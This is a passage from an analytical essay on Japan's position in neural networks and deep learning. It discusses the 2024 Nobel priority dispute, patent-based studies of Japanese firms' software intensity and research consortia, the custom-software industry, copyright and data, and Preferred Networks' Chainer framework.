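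The two essayists disagree about Japan's older AI researchers. The 2015 essay counts them as a strength, because students from the Fifth Generation years had become professors and were teaching the next generation. The 2017 essay complains that many leading professors had spent their careers on earlier methods and were little better than novices in deep learning. Both could be right. If the 2017 essay is accurate, the earlier AI boom may have slowed Japan's response to deep learning by filling senior posts with specialists in other methods. That would be a much weaker effect than taking money or researchers away from neural networks, and the evidence for it so far is mainly one person's impression.

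### The dispute over the 2024 Nobel Prize

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. Hsiung reports widespread frustration in Japan. An editorial in the Asahi Shimbun newspaper said that Japanese researchers should also have won, and the Japanese Neural Network Society congratulated the winners but also reminded people of Japan's pioneers.

Several foreign researchers also objected to the Nobel Prize. Schmidhuber argued that it overlooked Amari and Werbos (Fortune, 2024). Stephen Grossberg, an American who had worked on neural networks since 1957, also named both as earlier developers of backpropagation in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024). In March 2025, replying online to Bradford's announcement of a discussion, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize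 for plagiarism" and accused the winners of republishing Japanese and Ukrainian methods without citing the original papers.

Japanese researchers have a strong claim to priority on associative memory and a more complicated one on backpropagation. The Academy names Fukushima in its account of the prize and lists Amari's and Nakano's 1972 papers in its references, but it omits Amari from its history of backpropagation.

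The evidence for plagiarism is much weaker. Hsiung writes that the North American and Japanese groups reached their results independently, and Amari describes the later work as rediscovery. Amari says that Hopfield's paper cites him, but for a paper on self-organisation. Hopfield therefore knew of some of Amari's work, but this does not show that he had read the paper on associative memory.

The winners' defenders tend to see credit differently. In an earlier argument with Schmidhuber, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, LeCun said that having the germ of an idea does not earn someone credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replied that publication dates settle such disputes. When Grossberg claimed priority over Hopfield, Sara Solla wrote in a message, which Grossberg quoted in the same exchange (2024), that Hopfield's 1982 paper had received almost 28,000 citations. Citations are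 good evidence of influence but cannot show who was first. Okada concludes that the Nobel committee did not base the prize on who invented the ideas first.

In *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari, RIKEN Honorary Science Advisor* (2024), Amari praised Hinton for predicting what deep networks could do and Hopfield for attracting physicists to the field. He wrote that the research had origins "in Japan as well". He told Science Portal that he had considered omitting "as well" but decided that would be disrespectful to Rosenblatt and others who came before him.

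### Early invention and later leadership

Because Fukushima had published his design, LeCun could build on it without working at NHK. American banks were using networks derived from it while Japanese researchers were still developing the theory. Japan's early research gave it people who understood neural networks, but competitors elsewhere could use the same published ideas.

Even Canada did not keep its lead in neural networks. It supported the research through its unpopular years, and a Canadian university made the breakthrough of 2012 by winning the ImageNet contest. Google hired Hinton the following year, and Canada now produces far fewer notable models than the United States.

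Industrial robots are an example in the opposite direction. They were invented in the United States, but Japan led the field for about thirty years. These few cases are too selective a sample to measure how often inventors lose their lead, but they suggest that where a technology is invented is a poor predictor of which country will later build the most important systems.

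## Statistical studies of companies and research consortia

Companies everywhere could read the published research on neural networks, so Japan's position also depended on how its companies spent their research money. In *Going Soft*, Arora, Branstetter and Drev (2013) argue that innovation in information technology increasingly depended on software, and that American companies adapted to this better than Japanese ones. They suspect that Japan had too few software engineers. Other economists have measured how much Japanese companies gained from joining government research consortia.

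### The companies and their patents

Arora and colleagues followed 133 American and 77 Japanese companies from 1983 to 2004. All were large listed companies in electronics, semiconductors or IT hardware such as computers, with at least ten US patents each. Around 2000, these companies accounted for more than 70 percent of the US IT patents of each country's companies.

The panel leaves out companies that sell packaged software, such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google, because very few Japanese ones were listed on a stock exchange. Including such companies would have made the American results look even better.

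Arora and colleagues measured software intensity by taking IT patents that were not for software and calculating what share of the earlier patents they cited were for software. A disk drive patent that cites ten earlier patents, two of them for software, has a share of 20 percent. An IT patent counted as a software patent if it contained the words "software" or "computer program".

This share could rise simply because there were more software patents to cite. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that any one patent cites any other:

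chance = α × e^(−β₁a) × (1 − e^(−β₂a))

Here a is the number of years between the two patents. As a grows, the middle factor shrinks because inventions become obsolete, while the last factor grows because news of an invention takes time to spread. The multiplier α measures how much more or less likely a citation is for patents of a particular year, country and field.

By this measure, an IT patent granted in 2003 was about four times as likely to cite a given software patent as one granted in 1990. IT patents from Japan were 63 percent less likely than others to cite software patents, but only 31 percent less likely to cite IT patents in general.

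Citations are an indirect measure of how engineers work, since lawyers and patent examiners choose many of them. But employment figures are consistent with the trend. Software engineers made up 13 percent of the workforce in US computer manufacturing in 1999 and nearly 18 percent in 2007, according to an earlier version of the study (Arora, Branstetter and Drev, 2010).

### Patents per unit of research

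The main comparison uses a patent production function, an equation that predicts a company's patents from its research spending:

ln P = β ln R + δJ + s + t + e

P is the number of patents a company applied for in a year, and R is its research spending, adjusted for inflation. J is 1 for a Japanese company and 0 for an American one. The terms s and t allow for differences between segments and periods, and e is the error. The estimate of β is 0.98, so a company that spends 10 percent more on research tends to apply for about 10 percent more patents. δ measures the difference in patents between Japanese and American companies with the same research spending, and Arora and colleagues allowed it to change over time.

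They report that Japanese research spending yielded 70 percent more patents than the same amount of American spending in 1983 to 1988, but 20 percent fewer in 2000 to 2004. Their coefficients imply somewhat different figures. For the first period, δ is 0.736. Because the equation is in logarithms, the ratio of Japanese to American patents is e^0.736, or about 2.09, which means 109 percent more patents. The same conversion gives 14 percent fewer for the last period.

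The table applies this conversion to the coefficients that Arora and colleagues published for each segment. A value of 100 means that Japanese and American companies produced the same number of patents from the same spending.

| Segment | Software share of patents, US companies | Software share of patents, Japanese companies | 1983–88 | 1989–93 | 1994–99 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 8% | 2% | 94 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
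| Semiconductors | 13% | 1% | 179 | 152 | 110 | 92 |
| IT hardware | 24% | 6% | 334 | 287 | 229 | 119 |
| All segments | – | – | 209 | 154 | 123 | 86 |

Japanese companies' patents per unit of research fell relative to those of American companies by 64 percent in IT hardware, the most software-intensive segment, compared with 48 percent in semiconductors and 27 percent in electronics. This ordering is the main evidence that software contributed to the relative decline.

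Software may explain why Japanese companies' position worsened, but it does not explain which sector they were weakest in. In 2000 to 2004, they did worst in electronics, which depended least on software, and they were still slightly ahead in hardware.

The ordering is also uncertain. The panel has only 12 Japanese semiconductor companies. If the estimates for hardware and electronics are independent, the difference between the two falls is about 1.7 times its standard error, a little below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

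The size of the decline depends heavily on the version of the data. In the 2010 version, which ended in 1999, Arora and colleagues reported that Japanese companies produced 60 percent fewer patents than American ones from 1994 to 1999. In the later version, Japanese companies were still ahead in those years. Both versions show a decline, so that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

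Arora and colleagues also compared each company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, then estimated how much value investors placed on its accumulated research. From 1994 to 1999, investors put a positive value on the research of American companies but not on that of Japanese companies. The difference disappeared once the equation included each company's software intensity.

American technology shares were in a bubble for part of that period, but the difference was about as large from 2000 to 2004, mostly after the bubble had burst. Results for separate segments are less reliable. In electronics after 1993, Japanese companies have the advantage under one statistical method and American companies have it under another.

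### Recession, the yen and other causes

Japan's slump after 1990 is the most obvious alternative explanation, but the equation already accounts for lower research spending. Companies short of money would also tend to drop their weakest projects first, which should have raised patents per yen. And a general slump does not explain why hardware fell further than electronics.

Still, *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?* (Branstetter and Nakamura, 2003) found signs of a research slowdown in Japanese manufacturing as a whole during the 1980s and 1990s, so part of the decline in IT may have had causes unrelated to software.

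The yen rose sharply after 1985, which made Japanese exports more expensive. Arora and colleagues argue that this does not explain Japanese companies' losses relative to American rivals, because all segments faced the same exchange rate. Electronics sold more standard goods and so should have suffered most, yet it lost the least over the whole period. This argument works for the late 1990s but less well for the years just after the yen rose. Between 1983–88 and 1989–93, electronics companies lost 41 percent relative to their American rivals, while semiconductor and hardware companies lost about 15 percent. The yen may well have contributed to that early fall.

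For three other possible causes, Arora and colleagues removed the companies or patents concerned and repeated the analysis:

- Venture capital was stronger in the United States. They left out American companies that joined the stock market after the browser company Netscape, whose listing many people regard as the start of the internet boom.
- American universities had closer links with industry. They left out university patents and all company patents that cited them.
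- American companies owned important technical standards. They left out the owners of these standards.

The results hardly changed, and excluding NEC did not change them either. NEC had dominated personal computers in Japan because its machines could handle Japanese writing. It lost that advantage after 1991, when a group led by IBM Japan released an operating system that let IBM-compatible computers do the same without extra hardware.

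These checks rule out simple versions of the three explanations. But start-ups may have improved older companies by competing with them, and removing the start-ups from the panel does not remove that effect. Removing university patents misses what is probably the universities' largest contribution, training engineers.

### Scarce engineers or blind managers

Japanese companies may have used little software because they could not hire enough engineers, or because their managers failed to see how important software had become. Arora and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by studying research that Japanese companies did in the United States. If the problem was a shortage of engineers in Japan, the companies' American laboratories, which could recruit from a larger pool, should have done much more software work than their laboratories in Japan. If managers underrated software,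 they should have neglected it in both countries.

Software patents made up:

- 6 percent of the patents from Japanese companies' research in Japan
- 24 percent of the patents from Japanese companies' research in the United States
- about 17 percent of the patents from American companies' research in the United States

At least some Japanese managers were clearly willing to pay for software research, so they cannot all have overlooked its importance. The figures are weaker evidence that Japan had too few engineers.

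Companies may have divided their research between countries. A manufacturer might put its software laboratory in California, close to American customers and computer makers, and keep its hardware research near its Japanese factories. Software would then make up a large share of the patents from its American research, whether or not software engineers were scarce in Japan. This would also explain why the share was higher for Japanese companies in the United States than for American ones, which did their hardware research there too.

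The percentages are averages across companies, so a company with few patents counts as much as one with many. If one company has two American patents, both for software, and another has 200, ten of them for software, the average share is 52.5 percent, even though only 6 percent of the 202 patents are for software.

In the 2010 version, Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the test "does not rule out managerial myopia". Perhaps the companies that understood software set up software laboratories abroad, while the others did little software research anywhere. That version put the software share of Japanese companies' research at 33 percent in the United States and 24 percent in other foreign countries. The high share elsewhere suggests that California was not the only attraction. It is consistent with both a shortage at home and a policy of keeping hardware research in Japan.

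Comparing Japanese companies with one another would be a better test, and Arora and colleagues report one such comparison. Among the quarter of Japanese companies with the highest share of software patents, investors valued research more in software-intensive segments than in other segments. Among the quarter with the lowest share, investors valued it less in software-intensive segments. American companies showed the same patterns. This suggests that Japanese companies could benefit from software when they had the skills. But with all segments combined, Japanese companies with more software patents got less value from their research, so the evidence is mixed.

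### The supply of IT workers

Arora and colleagues also estimated how many new IT workers became available in the United States and Japan. In 1995 the American inflow was 68 percent larger than Japan's. By 2001 it was nearly three times as large, mainly because of H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work in the United States temporarily. In some of these years the United States admitted more IT specialists than its universities produced.

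The estimates depend on rough assumptions:

- They count all graduates in IT subjects, including hardware, although many graduates take other jobs.
- They assume that half of all foreign researchers, engineers and transferred staff entering Japan worked in IT, which is almost certainly too many.
- They include visa holders who worked for banks and insurance companies.
- They cover only new workers, not those already employed, and miss anyone whom a company trained as a programmer after a degree in another subject.

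The United States also had a little more than twice as many people as Japan, so its 68 percent lead in 1995 meant it had fewer new IT workers per person. By 2001 it had more per person, but Japanese companies had been declining since about 1990, so the growth in American immigration came too late to explain the first part of the decline. Arora and colleagues cite earlier studies that describe a shortage of software engineers in Japan from the 1970s onwards, which would have mattered more as products needed more software.

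American companies also sent software work abroad. Arora and colleagues used export figures to estimate that more than 120,000 people in India were working full time on software for American customers by 2001. Japanese companies bought no more than 15,000 person-years of foreign software work even in 2005.

Most of the immigrants and foreign contractors probably did routine programming and testing. Arora and colleagues argue that such work makes the best designers more productive. A designer with ten programmers to write and test code can try many more ideas than one who works alone.

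Japanese companies could have eased a shortage of programmers in the same way, but language barriers made this harder, and Japan's immigration rules limited recruitment from abroad. Managers who underrated software would also have bought little of it, so the low figure fits either a shortage or managers' underrating of software. Pay data would help distinguish the two explanations, because a real shortage should have raised programmers' pay relative to other engineers' pay.

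### The average effect of consortia

The Fifth Generation was one of many Japanese research consortia, and an average over many projects is a better guide to the policy than its most famous example. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, studied 195 projects, including 28 in semiconductors and computers. They estimated that joining one more consortium raised a company's US patents by about 2 to 5 percent, holding research spending constant. They also found that frequent participants spent more on research, and that part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

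Four years later, Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, compared members with similar companies that had not joined. They counted patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. In the strictest version of the analysis, which covered consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, the extra gain from membership was about 5 percent. Members would have a gain of that size if, for example, they went from 100 patents to 130 while non-members went from 100 to 124 (130 divided by 124 is about 1.05).

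The gains tended to level off during a project and rise after it ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara think companies held back some of their inventions. Before 1990, the consortium owned many patents from joint research, so a company could keep an invention for itself by waiting until the project ended.

Consortia worked better when their members had similar technical expertise and when the research was more basic. They seemed to work less well when members sold competing products, but that evidence was weaker. The size of the budget made little difference.

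The Fifth Generation project had a fairly promising design by these standards. It did basic research and brought together electronics companies with similar expertise, although they competed with one another. It cost more than five times as much as the average consortium, but that alone should not have made it more successful.

The studies do not measure whether a consortium chose the right technology. A project that led its members to patent more logic processors would have counted as a success even if a market for them never developed. An average gain of 5 percent suggests that consortia were of some use but were unlikely to make a country the leader in a new field.

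### Consortia for robot technology

Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2008), in *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*, applied similar methods to Japanese robotics. They studied 12 government projects and 13,711 robot patents from 316 companies between 1991 and 2004. To account for patent quality, they counted the claims in each patent, the separate statements of what it protects, because a patent with more claims usually covers more.

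They report that an additional consortium raised a company's patent claims by 2.3 percent on average, or by 13 percent when they included only companies that took part in the projects. The coefficients behind these figures are almost identical and imply about 17 percent more claims per additional consortium. The 2.3 percent figure is that effect multiplied by 0.14, apparently the average number of consortia per company in the full sample. This average is small mainly because most of the companies never joined a consortium.

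Even the larger figure is uncertain, because the government probably chose companies that were already good at research. Hitachi and Toshiba each took part in seven of 17 government robot programmes, while Toyota and Sony took part in none. Lechevalier and colleagues tried to correct for this selection by using companies' earlier participation to predict their later participation. The effect remained when they used participation three to five years earlier, but not when they went back further. They also found no effect on how often later patents cited a company's patents, although those data ended in 1997.

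The benefit became clear only between about 1998 and 2000. Lechevalier and colleagues credit a change in policy. Until then, the ministry had paid for separate robots with narrow purposes, such as delivering meals to disabled people. In 1998 it began a broader programme to develop humanoid robots, and later projects shared a common plan. The timing fits this explanation, but other things also changed in those years. The humanoid programme met some of its technical goals but produced nothing to sell.

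Only 1.9 percent of the robot patents, about 260, were for artificial intelligence, while 21 percent were for gripping hands. Another 13 percent were for image processing, and some of those may have used machine learning. Japanese robot companies were still putting much of their effort into mechanics and conventional control, so better robot research would not automatically have led to better learning software.

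### From 2004 to deep learning

The company panel shows that, shortly before deep learning took off, Japan's large electronics companies used less software in their research than their American rivals and had lost much of their earlier advantage in patents. Such companies probably had fewer people who could quickly start training large networks on graphics processors. However, the panel ends eight years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, and its measure of software does not separate neural networks from other programs.

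A shortage of programmers does not explain the result of the contest well, since a small university team won and the University of Tokyo finished second. The shortage could have mattered much more in the following years, when companies needed many engineers to build data systems and turn research into products. The panel covers too early a period to test this.

The panel also leaves out software companies, which later did most to develop deep learning, because Japan had too few listed ones for a comparison. American makers of computers and chips gained on their Japanese rivals, but few became leaders in AI models, while Google did. Japan's shortage of listed software companies may have more to do with its position in deep learning than the declining performance of its hardware makers.

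## Company histories: contract software, internet platforms and data

Japan had few listed software companies in the 2000s, but it produced a great deal of software. Michael Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, reports in *The Puzzle of Japanese Software* (Communications of the ACM) that the industry took in $73 billion in 2003 and that its home market was second only to the American one. Custom-built systems brought in 82 percent of the revenue. The other 18 percent came from packaged products, which a company writes once and sells to many customers, and video games made up most of that share.

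Suppose a payroll program costs 100 million yen to write. If it is custom-built, its one buyer has to cover the whole cost. As a package, it could sell to 1,000 companies for 1 million yen each and bring in 1 billion yen. Extra copies cost almost nothing, so the package maker can spend the surplus on research or a better version. A custom builder that wants to double its sales needs roughly twice as many programmers.

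### Software given away with the hardware

The economist Andrei Hagiu traces the preference for custom work to the 1960s in *Perspectives on the Japanese Software Industry* (2005), a column for RIETI, the economy ministry's research institute. MITI arranged for Japanese computer makers to license technology from different American partners: NEC from Honeywell, Toshiba from General Electric and Hitachi at first from RCA. Each partner had its own operating system, so a program written for one company's computers would not run on another's.

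The Japanese makers then found they could keep customers by supplying tailored software, often free. A bank with a Hitachi computer and Hitachi programs had to go back to Hitachi for every upgrade. IBM also bundled software with its computers until 1969, when antitrust pressure led it to charge for the two separately. Independent companies could then sell programs to the many users of IBM's System/360. Nobody forced the Japanese makers to do the same, and none of their computers had enough users to attract many independent developers.

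MITI did try to create a market for standard software. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes a series of mostly unsuccessful projects:

| Project | Years | Funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 billion yen | Failed to produce a common programming language |
| Package programme | 1970–78 | 10 billion yen | Acquired 70 programs, which had little appeal |
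| Software Module Project | 1973–76 | 3 billion yen | Produced little that customers wanted |
| Software Production Technology Project | 1976–81 | 7.5 billion yen | Built about 20 tools but failed to spread them widely |

Poor planning was partly to blame. The last project wrote its tools for PL/I, a programming language few people used, and for a way of working that was already becoming outdated. But buyers also resisted the package programme. They wanted tailored systems and insisted that computer makers supply software for free.

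A pattern recognition project that cost about 22 billion yen between 1971 and 1980 did better. Toshiba and Fujitsu used some of its results in post office machines that read addresses. Both companies already knew how to sell machines, and they could sell the software as part of them.

### Contractors and subcontractors

The largest software producers were the computer makers Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC and their subsidiaries. Most of them worked as system integrators, which build and maintain custom software for other organisations. The main contractor usually agreed the specification with the customer and passed parts of the work to smaller companies, which could hire their own subcontractors.

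Minetaki and Motohashi (2007), in *Empirical Analysis of Industrial Structure and Productivity of the Japanese Software Industry*, suggest that custom work, the large number of small companies and layers of subcontracting could explain the industry's reputation for low productivity. In a 2006 government survey, companies in the middle of the subcontracting chain were the least productive. They had neither the main contractor's relationship with the customer nor full control over the programming.

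Many analysts expected packaged software to replace custom work quickly. Rapp (1996) reported these predictions in *Customized Software* and put custom work at more than 85 percent of Japanese software spending. The 82 percent figure for 2003 measures revenue rather than spending, so the small difference means little, but packages clearly did not replace custom work quickly.

Large customers had some good reasons to keep their own systems. Hagiu gives the example of Toyota, which regarded its production software as valuable know-how and did not want to share it with other car makers. A package would have given Toyota's rivals the same tools. This reason is much weaker for ordinary accounting or payroll, where few companies gain an advantage from doing things differently.

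Custom work also kept each customer's data separate. A contractor that built systems for 100 factories might have seen all their records, but each customer would normally expect its records to stay private. A company that runs one service for 100 million people collects their data in one place and can use it to improve the service for everyone.

### The software factories

Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu set up "software factories", large programming organisations with standard procedures, shared tools and strict testing. Managers encouraged programmers to reuse existing code and checked quality at each stage, much as in a car plant.

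Customers reported fewer defects in Japanese software than in American software. A 1990 study by Cusumano and a colleague counted defects reported in the first year after delivery and found a median of 0.2 per 1,000 lines of code in 11 Japanese projects and 0.8 in 20 American ones. A larger study in 2003 found medians of 0.02 in 27 Japanese projects and 0.40 in 31 American ones. At those rates, a program of 500,000 lines would have 10 reported defects in Japan and 200 in the United States. Japanese programmers were also productive, measured by the amount of code they wrote.

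The comparison probably overstates the difference in quality. A custom program may have one customer, while a package has thousands who use it in unexpected ways and find more of its faults. The projects were also not a random sample of either country's software. But a twentyfold difference is too large to dismiss, and makes it hard to argue that Japanese programmers were generally incompetent.

Cusumano thought the low defect rates might reflect a rigid style of development, with too little experimentation. Robert Cole, a Berkeley scholar of Japanese business, made a similar argument in a talk summarised in Japan Society's *Robert Cole of U.C. Berkeley on the Japanese Software Industry*. He said American companies released imperfect products and improved them using customer feedback, while Japanese companies often waited until a product was perfect and lost the advantage of being first.

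A software factory works best when the customer can specify the right answer in advance, as with the tax a payroll program must deduct. Customers can rarely do this for machine learning, and a contractor who had promised fixed results by a fixed date would have had little room for the trial and error it requires.

Cole also blamed managers. He said most Japanese companies saw software as a way to make hardware work and information technology as a way to cut costs, and that the chief information officer was often part-time and usually had no say in strategy. *The Japanese Software Industry* (Cole and Nakata, 2014) likewise attributes the industry's weakness to a late understanding of what software could do, and to how the industry's structure had developed. This explanation is plausible, but Cole's talk was about typical managers and cannot show how many companies fitted the description.

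### Careers and start-ups

In *Reprogramming Japan* (2005), Marie Anchordoguy, a historian of Japan's high-technology industries, examines how lifetime employment, seniority-based pay and a credit-centred financial system affected computing and telecommunications. These institutions reinforced one another. An engineer who left a large company at 35 gave up years of future pay rises, and a start-up could seldom offer a secure salary to compensate. A bank could take a factory as security for a loan, but a new software company had little to offer except its staff and code.

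Long-term employment had advantages for hardware because a company could spend years training an engineer in its own production methods without worrying that a competitor would benefit. Companies also trained their programmers on the job. Cole (2013), in *Academic Entrepreneurship*, could not find comprehensive figures but reports that leading Japanese specialists believed well over half the country's software engineers had no formal education in the subject and had learned it at work.

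In Silicon Valley, people who changed jobs took general skills and ideas with them. Hagiu argues that this movement of people suited software, where inventions often build on one another and people can combine parts from different companies. Japanese engineers who stayed at one company learned its systems well, but fewer could take what they knew to a start-up.

### Search, advertising and the supply of data

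Deep learning offered internet companies a quick return. When someone searches for "red shoes" and clicks on the third result, the search engine records the query, the list of pages and the choice. That record is a training example that the user supplied for free. Advertising also produces training examples, because the company predicts which advertisement a person will click and soon finds out whether it was right.

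If a company earns $50 billion a year from advertising, a neural network that raises that income by just 1 percent brings in another $500 million a year, enough to pay for many researchers and processors. The company also already has data centres, because it needs them to run its services.

By 2015 the leading internet companies had invested heavily in machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Google bought the British start-up DeepMind in 2014 for about 40 billion yen, that Facebook opened laboratories in New York, California and Paris, and that the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng from Stanford. *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* adds that such companies paid large sums for the few available specialists.

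Translation was a particularly uncomfortable example for Japan, where researchers had worked on it for decades, many of them concentrating on the structure of language. In November 2016 Google introduced a neural network that learned to translate from a huge number of examples, and its quality astonished Japanese researchers. Much Japanese text was on the open web, so a foreign company could collect it.

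### Why Japan had few global platforms

Japan had successful internet companies, but most of their users were Japanese. The shopping company Rakuten and the portal Yahoo Japan collected large amounts of data in Japan. They had much less reach abroad than Google or Facebook, so they had fewer users over whom to spread the cost of research.

Much of the search technology was also foreign. The telephone company NTT opened a popular search site, goo, in 1997 with technology from the American company Inktomi and later changed to Google's. Yahoo Japan used Google's search engine for several years, switched to the American Yahoo's technology and went back to Google after 2010. Buying a good search engine made sense for each company, but it meant that fewer engineers in Japan learned how to build one, a skill that later proved useful for handling very large datasets.

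Language helps explain why Japanese internet services did not spread abroad. A service full of Japanese reviews or messages is of little use to most people in other countries. English-language services could reach people in many countries from the start, and once they had grown large, the companies behind them could afford to add Japanese. *Artificial Intelligence* described language as a major obstacle for Japan in the internet business but predicted that it would matter little in AI, where algorithms mattered most. That prediction was reasonable in 2015, when image recognition was the leading example of AI, but large language models later made text a central resource again.

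Language cannot explain everything, however. South Korea has fewer people than Japan and its own language, but Naver built a search engine that beat Google there. A local language made it hard for a company to reach global scale, but it could also protect the company at home, and it did not prevent Japan from developing its own search technology.

### Copyright law

Copyright is another common explanation. A search engine has to copy web pages to build its index, and most web pages are protected works. American companies could argue in court that this was fair use, a general exception for copying that a court considers reasonable. Japan's Copyright Act had only specific exceptions, and none clearly covered search engines until a 2009 amendment took effect in January 2010.

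Copyright law may have discouraged some investment, since a cautious company might have hesitated to put a search engine's computers in Japan, but it probably was not the main reason for Japan's dependence on foreign search technology. Japanese search sites operated before 2010, and a company could reduce the legal risk by copying web pages abroad. South Korea also had no general fair use exception until 2012, long after Naver had become the leading search engine there.

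The 2009 amendment also allowed people to copy works for statistical analysis by computer. By 2010, two years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, Japan had a copyright exception that covered much of what machine learning needs. It applied to commercial users as well as universities, but it limited what they could do with the copies, including sharing them with others.

In 2018 Japan widened its copyright exceptions. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets people use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses, such as data analysis. A company may copy novels to train a language model without permission, because the purpose is to extract patterns from the text. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for instance by taking a database that the owner sells for this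 kind of analysis. It also does not excuse a model's user who publishes a close copy of someone's novel.

Japan's copyright law is one of the world's most permissive on AI training, but it has not produced leading models in Japan. One reason is that it gave Japanese companies no advantage over foreign ones. A foreign company can train a model in Japan under the same rule, and American companies were already copying much of the web on the assumption that their own courts would call it fair use.

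The law also removed only one of the costs of training a large model. Companies still had to pay for processors, electricity and experienced engineers, and Japanese AI companies had raised less than 1 percent as much private money as American ones. Article 30-4 permits developers to copy works they can access, but it does not oblige other companies to hand over their customers' search histories, private messages or factory records.

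A fair test of the copyright law's effect would compare similar companies inside and outside Japan, or the same companies before and after 2018. Japan's lack of a lead in machine learning can show only that permissive copyright was not enough to produce one. Japanese developers might have done worse without it.

### What factory robots recorded

Japan's robot makers had machines in factories around the world, so in principle they could have collected data on a large scale. In 2016 Fanuc announced FIELD, a system to connect robots, machine tools and sensors. Preferred Networks, the Tokyo company that supplied its machine learning, described it as a way to improve the reliability, quality and speed of production.

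Fanuc's machines had built-in sensors. TenLinks, an engineering news site, lists bin picking, detecting unusual behaviour and predicting failures among their uses. Most of the data from these sensors was useful for maintenance but, like the records of a repeated weld, contained little about unfamiliar parts.

Robot makers also did not automatically control the factory data. Under Japanese civil law, people can own physical things but not information as such, so control of the data depended mainly on contracts and on who had access to it. The economy ministry published guidelines for such contracts in 2018. An amendment to the unfair competition law passed that year protects some data that companies share with a limited group.

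Factory owners had strong reasons to refuse to share data from their robots. Records of a robot's movements and speed could reveal how a car maker builds a new model, and large Japanese companies were known for guarding their methods. Fanuc's FIELD system processed data close to the machines, so it could respond quickly and much of the data could stay inside the factory.

This limited what companies could learn even about failures. Suppose that 50 factories have 20 robots each, and that each robot's gearbox fails once in ten years. Together the factories would have 100 failures a year, which might be enough to train a useful program, but each factory would have only two. An internet company avoids this problem because all its users accept its terms and send their data to the same place.

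### Preferred Networks and its partners

Preferred Networks seemed the company most likely to turn Japan's strength in machines into strength in AI. Preferred Infrastructure, a software company, set it up to specialise in deep learning and connected devices. According to Toyota (2017), Preferred Networks and Toyota began joint research in October 2014 on recognising objects and analysing data from vehicles.

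Industrial companies soon became investors in Preferred Networks as well as its partners. In August 2015 Preferred Networks (2015) announced that Fanuc would buy 6.0 percent of its shares for 900 million yen, implying a valuation of 15 billion yen. Toyota (2015) invested 1 billion yen that December and invested again in 2017. Preferred Networks (2017) then raised about 500 million yen each from Hitachi, Mizuho Bank, the trading house Mitsui, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY and, again, Fanuc.

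By 2019 a survey by the business newspaper Nikkei had estimated Preferred Networks' value at 351.5 billion yen, the highest of 181 Japanese start-ups. Synced's *Japanese Unicorn Preferred Networks Migrates Its DL Platform to PyTorch* (2019) gives the figure as $3.24 billion. The estimate was about 23 times the value implied by Fanuc's first purchase. Although it was not a sale price, it suggests that a shortage of money had not held the company back in its early years.

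These investors gave Preferred Networks access to machines and practical problems that few software start-ups had. According to Preferred Networks, it formed a joint venture with Fanuc and Hitachi in 2018, and each company contributed 10 million yen. In 2019 Toyota announced joint work with Preferred Networks on service robots, starting from Toyota's Human Support Robot (Toyota, 2019).

The arrangement also had a disadvantage, because a car maker, a robot maker and a bank need different systems, and working on all of them left fewer people for any single product. This resembled the older contract software business, although Preferred Networks did more research than an ordinary system integrator and released some of its most important software to the public.

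### How Chainer worked

Chainer was the best known of these releases. Preferred Networks published the framework, a set of ready-made programs for building and training neural networks, as open-source software in June 2015.

Most frameworks at the time required programmers to describe the whole network in advance, then prepared the calculations and ran the data through them. This worked well for images of a fixed size but was awkward for sentences, which vary in length. Programmers often had to pad short sentences with blanks or use special commands for loops.

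Chainer built its description of the network while the program was running, an approach that its developers called define-by-run. In simplified form, a program for sentences might look like this:

```
h = start
for word in sentence:
    h = layer(h, word)
error = (h - answer)**2
error.backward()
```

The loop applies the same layer once for each word, so the network has as many steps as the sentence has words. Chainer records every calculation as it happens, and the last line carries out backpropagation by following this record backwards.

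Programmers could also use ordinary Python commands and stop the program at any line to see what had gone wrong. But Chainer had to build a new record for every pass and could not plan the whole calculation in advance, which might have made it faster. Convenience often mattered more than speed in research, because people change their networks all the time.

### The move to PyTorch

Facebook's PyTorch, released in early 2017, used the same approach and, according to Preferred Networks, drew inspiration from Chainer. It soon had many more users than Chainer. Researchers who published a new method usually published their code too, and a growing share of that code was for PyTorch. Teams using Chainer had to rewrite the code before they could try the method. Each new PyTorch user made PyTorch more useful for the others, whatever the technical merits of the two frameworks.

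In December 2019 Preferred Networks announced that it would move its research to PyTorch and stop adding major features to Chainer. It said that frameworks were no longer a source of competitive advantage (Preferred Networks, 2019). The Chainer development team wrote in its own announcement that the main frameworks had become much alike, and that it preferred to support one with more users instead of building another with the same goals (Chainer, 2019).

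Preferred Networks' announcement also included a comment from Toyota's research institute, one of the company's closest partners. The institute had already used PyTorch for some time, rather than standardising on Chainer, and expected the change to make joint work easier.

Preferred Networks, a small Tokyo company, produced one of the most influential designs in the field with Chainer, and larger American companies adopted it. This is evidence against the view that Japanese companies could only build hardware or copy foreign software. But Preferred Networks could not match Facebook's number of developers and users. Company size probably mattered more here than nationality, since Microsoft also gave up its own framework, CNTK, in 2019.

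### Preferred Networks in 2026

Preferred Networks now develops language models, AI chips and computers that use those chips. In August 2026 it signed an agreement with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a maker of power plants, aircraft and defence equipment. Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) announced that Mitsubishi Heavy would invest 10 billion yen, subject to shareholders' approval, and that the two companies would develop AI for infrastructure and national security. One of their stated aims is to keep the technology, data and operating experience in Japan.

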